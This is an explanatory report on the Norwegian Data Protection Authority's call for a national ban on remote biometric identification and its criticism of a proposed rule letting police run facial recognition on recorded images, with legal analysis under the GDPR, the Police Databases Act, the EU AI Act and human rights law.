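# The Norwegian Data Protection Authority on facial recognition and biometric surveillance

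## Datatilsynet, facial recognition and the law that applies in Norway

Datatilsynet, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, is the independent agency that supervises the country's data protection law. It has asked for a general national ban on remote biometric identification. This means finding out who people are, usually at a distance and without their participation, by comparing their faces or other traits with a reference database. Datatilsynet has also criticised a government proposal to let the police run facial recognition on recorded images.

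Datatilsynet asked for a ban on 1 October 2025. According to *Norway’s DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition* (2025), a summary by the legal news service MLex, the request was part of Datatilsynet's opinion on a bill that would make the European Union's AI Act Norwegian law. Neither the request nor the criticism binds the government or the Storting, Norway's parliament.

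### Mandate, powers and resources

Datatilsynet is administratively under the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, but the Personal Data Act bars the ministry from instructing it in individual cases or in its professional work as a whole. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Datatilsynets og Personvernnemndas årsrapportar for 2025* (2026), the ministry's report to the Storting on the agency's work, also notes that the director, Line Coll, took office on 1 August 2022 for a six-year term, renewable once. The agency's independence matters in practice here because the AI bill came from the same ministry that funds the agency.

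Most of Datatilsynet's powers come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway has applied since 2018. The agency can reprimand an organisation, order it to change or stop what it is doing, and fine it. Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2025* lists 36 decisions with corrective measures or sanctions that year, including reprimands in 19 cases, orders in 16 and fines in two. The larger fine, 4 million kroner, was against the telecoms company Telenor, which appealed. In another 132 decisions, the agency found a breach but imposed no measure or sanction.

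In one of its 2025 decisions, Datatilsynet issued an order and a prohibition to the University of Tromsø. Such a prohibition applies to only one organisation. Banning a technique for everyone requires legislation, on which Datatilsynet can only advise. When Coll wanted a halt to sales of smart glasses in July 2026, she had to ask the Storting to consider one, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Datatilsynet*.

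Appeals against Datatilsynet's decisions go to Personvernnemnda, an independent privacy appeals board. According to Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, the board received 91 new cases in 2025 and closed 23, changing Datatilsynet's decision in eight of those. By December the actual waiting time had reached about 16 months, so a contested order can take a long time to become final.

Datatilsynet is small for its remit, with 65 employees at the end of 2025, 12 of them students on quarter-time contracts. Complaints from individuals more than doubled in a year, from 902 to 1,848, and the agency puts part of the rise down to AI tools that make complaints easier to write. Sanctions take longer to prepare than other decisions, so it avoided them where it could. Of its 55 inspections, 50 were part of one survey of digital learning tools in schools. Only one concerned the police. It examined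 how Kripos, the national criminal investigation service, handles the Schengen Information System, a database that European police and border authorities share. People can also ask Datatilsynet to check whether the police are processing their data lawfully, under section 59 of the Police Databases Act. Most of its work on policing, though, consists of complaints and opinions on draft laws.

Datatilsynet received 198 drafts for consultation in 2025 and answered 45. In nearly all its answers, it objected that the proposer had not properly assessed the consequences for privacy. In its opinion on giving the police and the security service access to IP data (records that help to trace internet users), it added that proposals for new police surveillance contain little about how the measures work in combination. Ministries may find it easy to dismiss an objection they hear so often, but Datatilsynet's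 opinions sometimes lead to changes. After Datatilsynet and others criticised a plan for national registers of children in kindergartens and schools, the government changed the bill considerably, though the agency still regards the registers as a major intrusion.

### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition starts with detection: the software finds the faces in a picture and usually straightens and scales each one. A neural network then turns each face into a template, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on large collections of photographs so that two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. Next comes comparison, in which the software calculates how alike two templates are. A common method treats the templates *a* and *b* as arrows in a space of many dimensions and takes the cosine of the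 angle between them:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A score of 1 means the arrows point in exactly the same direction. The operator picks a threshold *t*, and in the last step the software reports a match whenever *s* is at least *t*.

A match means that two face images are similar enough to pass a threshold somebody has chosen. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches, in which the system treats two different people as the same person, while raising it makes the system miss more of the people it should recognise. Better software reduces both errors, but with any given system the operator has to accept more of one to get fewer of the other.

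Legally, an ordinary photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it into a template. Lovdata's *The Police Databases Act* (2010), an unofficial English translation of the statute on police data, defines biometric data as the result of "specific technical processing" of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms the unique identification of a person.

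How the operator uses the templates matters more for privacy than how the software makes them. In verification, the system compares one face with one stored template to confirm a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In identification, it compares one face with many templates to find out whose face it is. In its guidelines on police use, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2023) treats the two as distinct functions of one biometric technology. Datatilsynet takes part in the board's work but has no vote.

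Datatilsynet wants to ban remote biometric identification. The key criterion in its definition, as translated and quoted in Biometric Update's *Norway’s data privacy watchdog seeks ban on remote biometric identification*, is that the people identified do not participate. Datatilsynet has been more receptive to biometric verification. In its regulatory sandbox, which gives developers guidance on the rules, it worked with the company Mobai on a system meant to lower the risks of using biometric data for digital verification.

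Remote identification can run in real time, on live images with no significant delay, or retrospectively, on images that already exist. Real-time identification allows an officer to stop someone on the spot. The templates and the comparison are the same in both cases, but with stored video the police can look for a person who was of no interest to anyone when the camera filmed them.

Norwegian police were already doing retrospective searches in 2022. In a letter that June, Kripos, the Norwegian National Criminal Investigation Service (2022), wrote that it used automated facial recognition to search the police photo register with images from investigations. A search could find only people whose photographs were in the register. Specialists at Kripos reviewed all the results, and the service did not use real-time monitoring.

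Review by specialists matters because of what happens to small error rates when the number of comparisons is large. The following example is an illustration with invented figures. Cameras at a public event scan 100,000 people against a watchlist of 1,000. The false-match rate is one in a million for each comparison, which sounds negligible. But the system compares every visitor with all 1,000 people on the list, so the chance that an innocent visitor sets off at least one alert is

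1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand, if the errors are independent of one another. Suppose that ten people on the list are really there and that the system recognises nine of them. The other 99,990 visitors set off about 100 false alerts. Of 109 alerts in all, nine are right, roughly one in twelve. If the police lengthen the list to 10,000 names and the same ten people turn up, the false alerts rise to about 1,000 and the correct ones stay at nine.

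An operator can raise the threshold and lose some of the nine, or have staff check every alert. Checking is easier with recorded images, where a specialist can take an hour over a doubtful match, than at a live event, where staff must decide before the person walks away. Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet (2026), Norway's Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud, is sceptical of remote biometric identification in general because the technology is often less accurate for certain groups. The average error rate in a calculation like the one above may be far too low for people in those groups.

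### The legal layers

The rules depend on who uses facial recognition and for what purpose. The GDPR applies to private companies and most public bodies. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person, with some exceptions. One is explicit consent. Another is processing that is necessary for a substantial public interest, provided it is based on a law that is proportionate and contains safeguards. Anyone relying on an exception also needs a legal basis under Article 6.

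Consent can work for verification, since the person is present and can refuse if there is another way in. It works badly for remote identification because a camera at an entrance has to make a template of every face before the system can tell who has consented.

The GDPR covers the administrative and civil duties of the police, such as issuing passports. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive covers crime-fighting, and Norway has implemented it through the Police Databases Act and its regulations. Section 7 of the Act lets the police process biometric data to identify someone only if this is "strictly necessary for the purpose of the processing". Section 5 requires only that the processing of ordinary personal data be necessary. Section 7 is old relative to the technology, and none of the later amendments that Lovdata lists changes it.

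Other provisions of the Act matter when cameras film crowds. In individual criminal cases, the police follow the Criminal Procedure Act. Outside those cases, section 5 lets them process data to combat crime only about people with links to crime or to criminals, actual or likely victims, and informants. Most people in a crowd are none of these. Section 8 gives the police four months to find out whether data meet the ordinary requirements of purpose, necessity and relevance. It does not list section 7 among the requirements that can wait, so on the wording of the Act, section 7's strict test applies from the start.

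Section 7 is also very short. It names no technology or offences and requires no court order. The police themselves judge, in the first instance, what is strictly necessary. The Norwegian National Criminal Investigation Service thought this was enough. In a 2022 letter responding to the draft European guidelines, it said the draft required too much detail from national lawmakers. It argued that specific legislation quickly becomes obsolete, and that technology-neutral rules could govern present and future uses of facial recognition. It added that the method gives the police no information they could not get by analysing the same photograph by hand.

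That last argument is weaker than it looks. An officer can compare two photographs by eye, but no police force could compare every image from every investigation with a whole register that way, and the intrusion grows with the number of searches. The letter is also inconsistent, since Kripos complained that limiting facial recognition to what is "strictly necessary" might hamper a useful tool, a page after stating that Norwegian law already sets this condition. The Ministry of Justice and Public Security has since proposed a section 7 a. According to KK-utvalget's *Høringssvar 16. januar 2026* (2026), an opinion from the committee that oversees police interception of communications, the new section would state that retrospective identification is lawful where the conditions of section 7 are met.

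Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and section 102 of the Norwegian Constitution protect private life and take precedence over both the GDPR rules and the police rules. Neither forbids facial recognition outright. Under Article 8, the state may interfere with private life if the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and goes no further than is necessary in a democratic society. The law must be clear enough for people to foresee when the authorities may act, and more serious intrusions require a clearer law. A search could therefore satisfy the wording of section 7 and still violate Article 8.

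Norway's press organisations regard retrospective identification as a serious interference under both provisions. Their opinion on the police proposal, *Høring regulering av politiets bruk av KI til etterfølgende biometrisk fjernidentifikasjon* (Presseorganisasjonene, 2026), also cites the Privacy Commission, an official inquiry that in 2022 found facial recognition in public places hard to reconcile with fundamental rights.

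The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds rules for AI systems themselves, including limits on real-time identification by the police. It does not yet apply in Norway, which is outside the EU and adopts EU legislation through the Agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA). The Act must be added to that agreement and implemented by a Norwegian statute. A Norwegian bill would incorporate the regulation directly. *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), an opinion on the bill by the national human rights institution (Norges institusjon for menneskerettigheter), contrasts this approach with the short, simple statutes that Norwegians are used to.

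The government first planned for the law to take effect in late summer 2026. It now hopes to put a bill to the Storting in spring 2027, but that depends on negotiations with the EU, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). In October 2026, Funderud's *Nye KI-regler* (2026) still described a ban on using AI to read employees' emotions as on its way to Norway. Norwegian companies must already follow the Act when they supply systems for use in the EU. Karianne Tung, then minister of digitalisation, told the news agency NTB in August that data protection law and the Penal Code already apply to AI in Norway, so the delay does not leave it unregulated.

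## The call for a national ban on remote biometric identification

Datatilsynet asked for the ban in its consultation response on the Norwegian AI bill. The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance had sent out a draft of the bill on 30 June 2025, with responses due by 30 September. Digital Policy Alert's *Norwegian Data Protection Authority submitted consultation statement* dates the response to 29 September, and the agency probably published it on 1 October. The wording here comes from Biometric Update, which quotes the response in English translation.

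### What Datatilsynet wants to prohibit

Datatilsynet's definition of remote biometric identification closely follows the one in the AI Act. It applies only when the people identified do not participate, but it sets no condition about time, place or user. It therefore covers both a live camera at a railway station and a search through last month's recordings, whether by a shopkeeper or a police officer. Datatilsynet asked for a general ban on remote biometric identification, regardless of purpose.

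Kripos already compares images from investigations with the police photo register. Taken literally, the ban would end this practice, because the person in the image takes no part in the search.

Datatilsynet's main reason was that the technology interferes seriously with private life. It added that the technology may also affect freedom of expression and assembly. In *Høringssvar til Forslag om endringer i politiregisterloven og politiregisterforskriften* (2026), its opinion on the later police proposal, the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud (LDO) argued that people can only really exercise these freedoms if they can act anonymously, and that the technology would make it almost impossible to move about anonymously outside the home. With a large enough database, facial recognition can turn a recording of a demonstration into a list of names, and someone who knows this may stay at home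 even if nobody ever runs the search. How many people would stay at home is hard to measure, so this part of the case rests more on principle than on evidence.

In 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, EDPB and EDPS (2021) called for a general ban on using AI to recognise people automatically in public places. (The EDPS, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions.) The two bodies argued that remote identification has grave consequences for people's expectation of anonymity in public. EU legislators adopted a much narrower ban but let each country go further, which Datatilsynet wants Norway to do.

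### What the AI Act bans, and what it leaves to other law

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act prohibits the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The ban does not apply if the images are old, the place is closed to the public or the operator is not enforcing the law. Publicly accessible spaces include privately owned places, such as shops and stadiums, if an undetermined number of people can enter.

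The ban has exceptions for uses that are strictly necessary for one of these aims:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes in an annex to the Act, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

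Under Article 5(5), police can use these exceptions only if their state has passed a law allowing some or all of them. Without such a law, the ban has no exceptions in that state. A court or an independent administrative authority must also approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data.

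Article 5(5) also lets states adopt stricter laws on remote biometric identification. The sentence allowing this mentions neither real-time use nor the police, so it can support a wider ban like the one Datatilsynet wants. For private use, states can also rely on Article 9 of the GDPR, which lets them set further limits on processing biometric data.

Popular summaries tend to overstate what the Act prohibits. A fact box at Digi.no, based on material from the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom), lists real-time facial recognition in public places as an example of AI under a total ban. Article 5(1)(h) does not apply to a shopping centre that scans its customers, though a reader of the fact box could easily conclude that the Act prohibits this. The table shows how the Act treats different uses in the EU.

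| Who identifies people, and how | Position under the AI Act | Other Norwegian rules |
|---|---|---|
| Police, live, in a place open to the public | Banned, unless national law opens an exception | Police Databases Act, human rights law |
| Police, on recorded images | Permitted as high-risk, with special conditions in Article 26(10) | Police Databases Act, human rights law |
| Police, live, in a place closed to the public | Permitted as high-risk | Police Databases Act, human rights law |
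| Private operator, live or on recorded images | High-risk, but outside the ban | GDPR |
| Public body outside law enforcement | High-risk, but outside the ban | GDPR, human rights law |

"High-risk" means that the supplier and the user must meet requirements such as testing, documentation and human oversight. This classification does not make an otherwise illegal use legal. Datatilsynet's ban would cover every row of the table.

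### Is it already illegal?

Datatilsynet wrote that the ministry "is assuming that such use is illegal today in any case". It answered that "borderline cases and situations of doubt may arise", so the law should expressly prohibit it.

The disagreement depends on what "such use" means, and Biometric Update does not quote the ministry's paper. In the translated passage, the phrase seems to refer to remote biometric identification in general. The assumption would be wrong for that whole category, because Kripos openly searches recorded images and the Ministry of Justice and Public Security considers that section 7 of the Police Databases Act can allow this. The paper most likely refers to live identification in public places, since national legislators are to take a position on that use under Article 5. It may also refer to private use.

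A hypothetical case shows how far the assumption holds. A football club scans everyone at its turnstiles against photographs of 200 people it has banned from matches. At the police's request, it also adds photographs of five men wanted for stabbings, and an officer gets an alert if one of them turns up.

The ministry's assumption looks sound for the club's own list, which is the easier case. The club cannot get every spectator's consent before the system scans them, so it would probably need a statutory basis to satisfy Article 9 of the GDPR.

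Scanning for the men on the police list is harder to rule out under current Norwegian law. The AI Act would treat scanning on behalf of the police as law enforcement and ban it, but the Act does not yet apply in Norway. The police could argue that the scanning is strictly necessary, as section 7 of the Police Databases Act requires, because the five men are dangerous, are known to attend matches and cannot be spotted by eye in a crowd. Section 5 limits whose data the police may process, but it would not clearly stop them because the stabbings are individual criminal cases.

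The best argument against the police comes from human rights law. The system makes a template of every spectator to find five men. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the rights of a peaceful protester whom the police had identified and located with facial recognition. The court held that such use requires detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially when the recognition is live. Section 7 contains no such rules, so a court would probably find the stadium search unlawful.

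The ministry may therefore be right about the result in both halves, but the second requires a chain of legal argument. Until a court has ruled, the police can reasonably believe they are acting lawfully. The club and the police can each claim that the other is responsible for the scanning. Datatilsynet could order them to stop, but an appeal to Personvernnemnda takes more than a year. With an express ban, the club would have known before it bought the cameras that the scanning was prohibited.

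A ban would have its own borderline cases. If the club offered a fast lane for season-ticket holders who participated by registering their faces, the camera would also scan non-participating spectators who wandered into the lane. Expressly banning one practice can also encourage people to argue that anything just outside the ban is allowed. Careful drafting can deal with both problems, and neither is a strong reason against a ban.

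The ministry's assumption that live identification is already illegal is a weak objection to banning it. If the assumption is correct, a ban takes nothing away from anyone who follows the law, and if it is wrong, the ban prohibits a practice that is currently legal. Datatilsynet's proposal would mainly change the law on retrospective identification by the police. To oppose that part, the ministry would need to argue that the searches are useful enough to justify the intrusion.

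### The parts that may fall outside the EEA Agreement

Norway could adopt the AI Act without being bound by its rule on police use of live biometric identification. According to the government's EEA note, reproduced in the legislation database Europalov, the Act has two legal bases in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114 concerns the internal market, which the EEA Agreement extends to Norway. Article 16 concerns the protection of personal data, including in police work, but police and criminal justice cooperation falls outside the EEA Agreement. Norway takes part in some of that cooperation through separate agreements, such as the one on Schengen.

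Denmark has an opt-out from EU justice policy, and the Act's preamble lists the rules that do not bind it when its police and courts process personal data. They include the ban in Article 5(1)(h), the conditions for exceptions in Article 5(2) to (6), and Article 26(10) on recorded images. If the EEA Agreement leaves out the same rules for a similar reason, Norway will not have to adopt the part of the Act that matters most for facial recognition by the police.

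Datatilsynet asked the government to adopt the entire regulation, including, according to MLex, the parts that EEA rules do not cover. It argued that people in Norway should not have weaker legal protection than people in the EU. The Storting is free to do this because a state can restrict its own police without an EU obligation. Full adoption would prohibit the police use in the stadium example, unless the Storting also permitted one of the exceptions, but it would not affect the club's own list.

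Norges institusjon for menneskerettigheter also supported incorporating the Act and ratifying the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The Storting will have to vote whatever the government chooses, because incorporation requires changes to Norwegian law and has budgetary consequences. Norway will therefore make its agreement to the EEA Joint Committee's decision conditional on the Storting's consent.

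### Who should supervise police use

The government has chosen Nkom, the telecoms regulator, as the coordinating market surveillance authority for the AI Act, the lead among the national bodies that enforce it. The ministry, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, told Datatilsynet this in a supplementary letter of instructions, *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025*. Other agencies will supervise their own fields.

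Datatilsynet welcomed a role as one of these authorities and asked for responsibility for high-risk AI systems in law enforcement. For biometric systems used by the police, Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires states to appoint either the data protection authority or another body that meets the independence requirements of the Law Enforcement Directive. Nkom could coordinate the whole system without meeting those requirements, but it would have to meet them to supervise police biometrics.

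Datatilsynet's first condition was funding. In its annual report, it writes that efficiency measures alone will not let it do its existing work in a fully responsible way, and that small complaints already take time from inspections. If it were given the role of overseeing the police without new staff, it would have few people to use its power to inspect police systems.

Datatilsynet also asked that it and any appeals body be independent, and that the appeals body have enough expertise. Finally, it wanted market surveillance authorities to be able to go to court in important cases. A company that loses before an appeals body can do so. The dating app Grindr went to court after Personvernnemnda upheld the 65 million kroner fine that Datatilsynet had imposed in 2021, and lost twice. Unless the law gives the authority a similar right, it cannot challenge an appeals body's ruling, even one that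 weakens the rules for everyone.

The Equality Ombud (LDO) and Juristforbundet, the Norwegian lawyers' association, saw the same weakness. LDO's *Høringssvar til KI-loven* (2025) called for Nkom to have more independence and the right to bring cases to court. Juristforbundet wanted the coordinating body, whether Nkom or a new agency, to work closely with Datatilsynet and other specialist authorities. It also asked for a review of digital supervision as a whole and thought a single digital regulator might be most effective over time. Such a regulator would make it easier to know where to complain, but it would have to meet the Act's independence requirements before it could supervise the police.

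Datatilsynet, Nkom and the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency are cooperating for now. They signed an agreement in 2025 and are preparing joint guidance and a regulatory sandbox for AI.

### Narrower bans, and the case for live police use

Datatilsynet's proposal is among the strictest in the Norwegian debate. The Privacy Commission recommended a ban in public spaces in 2022. Its report, *NOU 2022* (Regjeringen.no, 2022), treats privacy as a collective value as well as an individual one, partly because vulnerable groups need protection from improper intrusion. That reasoning applies to facial recognition in public, where one person's consent does not cover the other people in the camera's view. A ban limited to public spaces would still not cover searches of photographs stored on a computer.

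The Consumer Council's position is closest to Datatilsynet's. It asked the ministry to use Article 5(5) for a general ban, especially on commercial use (Forbrukerrådet, 2025). This emphasis on commercial use fits a gap in the Act, which restricts companies less tightly than the police. The Equality Ombud asked for a general ban on real-time use. That would stop live scanning by shops and the police but not the searches Kripos already does, although the Ombud sharply criticised retrospective identification a couple of months later.

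The Progress Party, the largest opposition party in the Storting, instead wants to let the police identify people in real time, as in Sweden. The Swedish Bar Association (Sveriges advokatsamfund) points out that the AI Act applies directly in Sweden, so the police need a national law before they can use any of the exceptions. The Swedish government proposed such a law in *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (Regeringen, 2025), which it sent for legal review on 27 November 2025. It argued that shootings and bombings in criminal circles are a serious problem for society and that the police must have effective tools against them.

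Live identification is easiest to defend when a delay of minutes matters. If someone has abducted a child, a live match could lead an officer to the child, while a search of yesterday's recordings would show only where the child had been. Datatilsynet's proposed ban would forbid live identification even in this case, and Biometric Update quotes no argument from the agency for accepting that consequence.

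One argument for a ban is that a live search for even one child works only if cameras and software are already in place, and it scans everyone who passes them. Once the police have that equipment, only the law limits whom they look for, and a later Storting can lengthen the list of crimes. The choice therefore depends on how far one trusts those limits to hold. Court approval, which the AI Act requires, makes the Swedish approach considerably safer than live use under section 7 would be, but it does not reduce the number of faces the system scans.

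### The government's answer and the progress of the bill

The government will formally answer Datatilsynet with the bill, which had not reached the Storting by early December 2026. Ministers' statements on smart glasses give some indication of the government's position. In June 2026 Karianne Tung, then minister of digitalisation, rejected a ban on the glasses. *Vil ikke forby overvåkningsbriller* (Trong-Johansen, 2026) reports her view that Norway already had rules that protect well against unlawful surveillance. Datatilsynet had met much the same argument in the AI consultation. By 5 October, however, the government wanted a temporary ban on the glasses in selected places, according to *Vil innføre midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026). It has made no such promise about remote biometric identification. Torgeir Micaelsen, whom Funderud names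 as minister in an article of 9 October, is now responsible for the bill.

The timetable has slipped by about a year. When the ministry wrote to Datatilsynet in 2025, it was aiming for a bill in spring 2026, but the target is now spring 2027. In August 2026 Tung told NTB that the government would first hold another consultation that autumn on the changes in the EU's simplification package. NTB added that, according to the Storting's EEA information, it was still unclear when the Act would become part of the EEA Agreement.

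The EU has meanwhile amended the Act. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, Article 5 now also prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The amendments also postponed the rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, to 2 December 2027.

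If the Storting passes the law in 2027, Norway could still have the high-risk rules in place at about the same time as the EU. It is much further behind on the prohibitions. The EU's ban on live police identification has applied since February 2025, while in Norway only section 7 and human rights law still govern police use.

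## Police searches of recorded images: the proposal and Datatilsynet's objections

The Ministry of Justice and Public Security wants an explicit rule in the Police Databases Act that would let the police use AI to identify people in recorded images. It sent out a draft on 21 November 2025 (case 25/6692), with responses due in mid-January 2026. The government does not plan to allow real-time identification, according to MojaNorwegia's *Is the Norwegian Right Pushing for a Police State?* (2026).

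### The ministry's draft

The proposal's main provision would make retrospective identification lawful wherever the police meet the conditions in section 7, above all that the processing is strictly necessary for its purpose. The ministry added that the Act's other requirements still apply, such as a defined purpose and correct, up-to-date data. KK-utvalget, the interception oversight committee, numbers the provision section 7 a, while the press organisations (Presseorganisasjonene) refer to it as 7 b.

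The draft does not limit searches to serious crime or require concrete suspicion. Tekna (2026), a union of 117,000 scientists, technologists and students, says the ministry deliberately set no such limits. The police could search any images they lawfully hold, whatever their source. According to Tekna, these include video from public and private cameras, phones, drones and dashcams, as well as pictures from social media.

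A new section 24-3 in the regulations would require a prosecutor to approve a targeted search for someone the police suspect or a court has convicted. The police would not need approval for "initial identification", which roughly means finding out who an unknown suspect is. The ministry admits that the two kinds of search are hard to tell apart in practice and that much of today's use would not need approval. The security service, PST, could also use the technology in preventive work without prior approval.

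According to KK-utvalget, the ministry took the AI Act's level of protection as its starting point. Article 26(10) sets the special conditions for retrospective identification by the police, though the EEA Agreement may leave that paragraph out. The table compares the ministry's draft with Article 26(10). Its entries on exemptions, targeting and human control are based on Tekna's reading of the draft.

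| Point | AI Act, Article 26(10) | Norwegian draft |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that need approval | Targeted searches for a suspect or convicted person | The same |
| Who approves | A court, or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to court review | A prosecutor |
| When | In advance, or within 48 hours | In advance, with later approval in some cases |
| Exempt from approval | Initial identification of a potential suspect, from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence | Initial identification, with unclear limits |
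| Necessity | Strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence | Strictly necessary for the purpose of the processing |
| Targeting | No untargeted use without a link to an offence, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of an offence or a specific missing person | No equivalent requirement |
| Human control | No decision with adverse legal effects on the system's output alone | No explicit requirement |
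| If approval is refused | Stop at once and delete the data | Section 51 of the Police Databases Act governs the material |
| Records | Document every use | Document every use |
| Reports | Annual reports to the data protection and market surveillance authorities | Ministry in doubt about reports to Datatilsynet |

The two necessity tests differ considerably, although they look alike. Under the Act, the police must be investigating a specific offence, a limit that Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman (JO) cites in *Yttrande över promemorian Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering*. The Norwegian test depends on how the police define their purpose. "Solving the robbery on 3 March" is narrow, while "preventing robberies in the city centre" could justify searching a large amount of video.

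### One image from a robbery

Suppose a man robs a kiosk and a camera records his face. The police obtain the recording under existing powers, which the draft does not change. They do not know who he is, so they send a still to Kripos, which already runs facial recognition searches for the police districts. Kripos compares the still with the police photo register. This is initial identification, so no prosecutor has to approve it. The police decide for themselves whether the search is strictly necessary.

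The search produces a candidate, and a specialist at Kripos thinks the faces match. The investigators now have a named suspect and want to know where he went. They collect 300 hours of video from shops, a bus station and several dashcams, and they want software to find him in it. The software has to make a template of every usable face in the video. A prosecutor must approve this search because it targets a known suspect. The police must also document it, and Datatilsynet can demand the information it needs to check what they did.

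The investigators also want to talk to a witness, a woman who stood behind the robber in the queue. As worded, the approval rule applies only to suspects and convicted people, so the police could search the same 300 hours for her without asking a prosecutor. The approval rule in Article 26(10) has the same gap, but the Act would at least require the search to be strictly necessary for investigating the robbery. It is odd to give the suspect a safeguard that the witness lacks, since she has done nothing to attract police attention.

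### The case for the police

Astri Aas-Hansen, the minister of justice who proposed the rules, told the press that using AI in investigations is important in the fight against crime and can help identify suspects. She acknowledged that some of the tools may infringe on privacy. The Equality Ombud is sceptical, but accepts that accurate tools could help the police solve more cases. It adds that a higher clear-up rate also affects public trust in the police.

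In the kiosk robbery, police without facial recognition might publish the still and ask for tips, which would show the man's face to the whole country and expose anyone who looks like him. A search of the photo register by a few specialists is arguably less intrusive.

The ministry also stresses, correctly, that the draft gives the police no new powers to collect images, though this understates the change. The police can learn little about the people in 300 hours of video that nobody has time to watch, but once software can search it by face, they can follow any one of those people from camera to camera.

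Kripos had complained in 2022 that draft European guidelines demanded too much detail of lawmakers. It took a related position on the Privacy Commission's recommendations about reusing data in public administration. It doubted that people would see reuse as a breach of trust if they were well informed about the reasons, and it considered the legislative process well suited to weighing the interests involved. Relying on that process makes it important that the Storting knows what it is voting on, and Datatilsynet's objection is about whether it does.

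### Datatilsynet's objection

Datatilsynet probably sent its opinion in the first half of January 2026, because the opinion is not in the agency's list of consultation responses for 2025 and Tekna cited it on 16 January. Tekna and Presseorganisasjonene both describe its main point.

According to Presseorganisasjonene, Datatilsynet objected that the consultation paper does not assess the consequences for privacy. This makes it harder for those consulted, and for the Storting, to judge how intrusive the proposal is and whether it is necessary and proportionate to its aims. According to Tekna, Datatilsynet thought the lack of a real assessment gives them a weak basis for a decision. The press organisations also endorse Datatilsynet's comments on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, without repeating them. Neither account mentions the general ban that Datatilsynet had requested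 a few months earlier.

Datatilsynet has raised this objection with the ministry before. In its 2025 opinion on police access to IP data, it wrote that new proposals for police surveillance commonly include little about the consequences for privacy. When the ministry proposed to clarify when the police may give information to banks, Datatilsynet answered that the ministry had not explained well enough how this would work in practice, which made the effects on privacy hard to assess.

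Other readers of the paper found the same gap. Tekna wrote that the paper cites the Constitution, Article 8 and the *Glukhin* judgment but discusses only general legal principles. Tekna found no analysis of how much data the police could search, what would happen after a false match, or whether people would become more reluctant to speak and assemble freely. The Equality Ombud noted that the paper mentions the tests of legitimate aim and necessity but does not apply them to the proposal.

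The ministry could reply that the police will assess the risks when they choose a system. Tekna bases its demand for an assessment on Article 35 of the GDPR, which does not apply to crime-fighting. Article 27 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires a similar assessment, but from the police, before they begin the processing. An assessment at that stage may improve the system, but it comes too late to inform the Storting's decision on whether the police may use the technology at all. The ministry could answer several of the questions now, including how many searches Kripos runs, for which offences, how many people are in the photo register and how often a search has helped to solve a case.

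Aas-Hansen's statement contains no such figures. KK-utvalget urged the police to evaluate how useful the method is, given how intrusive it can be. Without that information, the "strictly necessary" test is hard to apply even in a single case. Datatilsynet's objection is procedural but strong, because the draft relies so heavily on that test.

### How precise the law must be

Kripos's argument for technology-neutral rules is a reasonable objection to naming a type of software in a statute. It does not apply to a minimum level of seriousness for the offence, which would not become outdated as technology changes. A rule reserving the technology for crimes with a maximum sentence of, say, three years or more would be precise and technology-neutral. The kiosk robbery would qualify, but shoplifting from the same kiosk probably would not.

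Presseorganisasjonene want the requirements of necessity, purpose and proportionality written into the new section itself, not covered by references to other provisions. They also complain that the paper does not mention freedom of expression. A source who meets a journalist in a café may be recorded by several cameras, and the risk of being identified later may be enough to prevent the meeting. The draft has no exception for footage of such meetings.

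Other Nordic governments are preparing more specific rules. Sweden's Government Offices (Regeringskansliet) drafted a separate act on police and customs use in *Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering i efterhand* (2025). According to Tekna, Denmark has limited police use to a fixed-term pilot project, which it will evaluate before any national rollout.

The ministry asked whether the rule should cover only faces. Its draft covers all biometric data, to allow for future developments, although it is not meant to apply to searches of the DNA and fingerprint registers. Since the Police Databases Act's definition includes behavioural traits, the rule could also apply to software that recognises people by how they walk. KK-utvalget wants to limit the rule to facial images because, according to the consultation paper, facial recognition is what the police will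 use. The limit would barely restrict the police today. If they later want to use gait recognition, the ministry can propose allowing it and explain how well it works.

### Who should approve a search

The ministry chose prosecutors as the approving body partly for efficiency, and pointed out that neither the AI Act nor the European Convention requires that body to be independent. Some Norwegian prosecutors work inside the police districts, and the ministry asked whether they or a higher level of the prosecuting authority should decide. Tekna, the Equality Ombud and KK-utvalget would rather have the courts decide. KK-utvalget argues that prosecutors have their own interest in the case. If prosecutors keep the task, it wants a higher level to decide.

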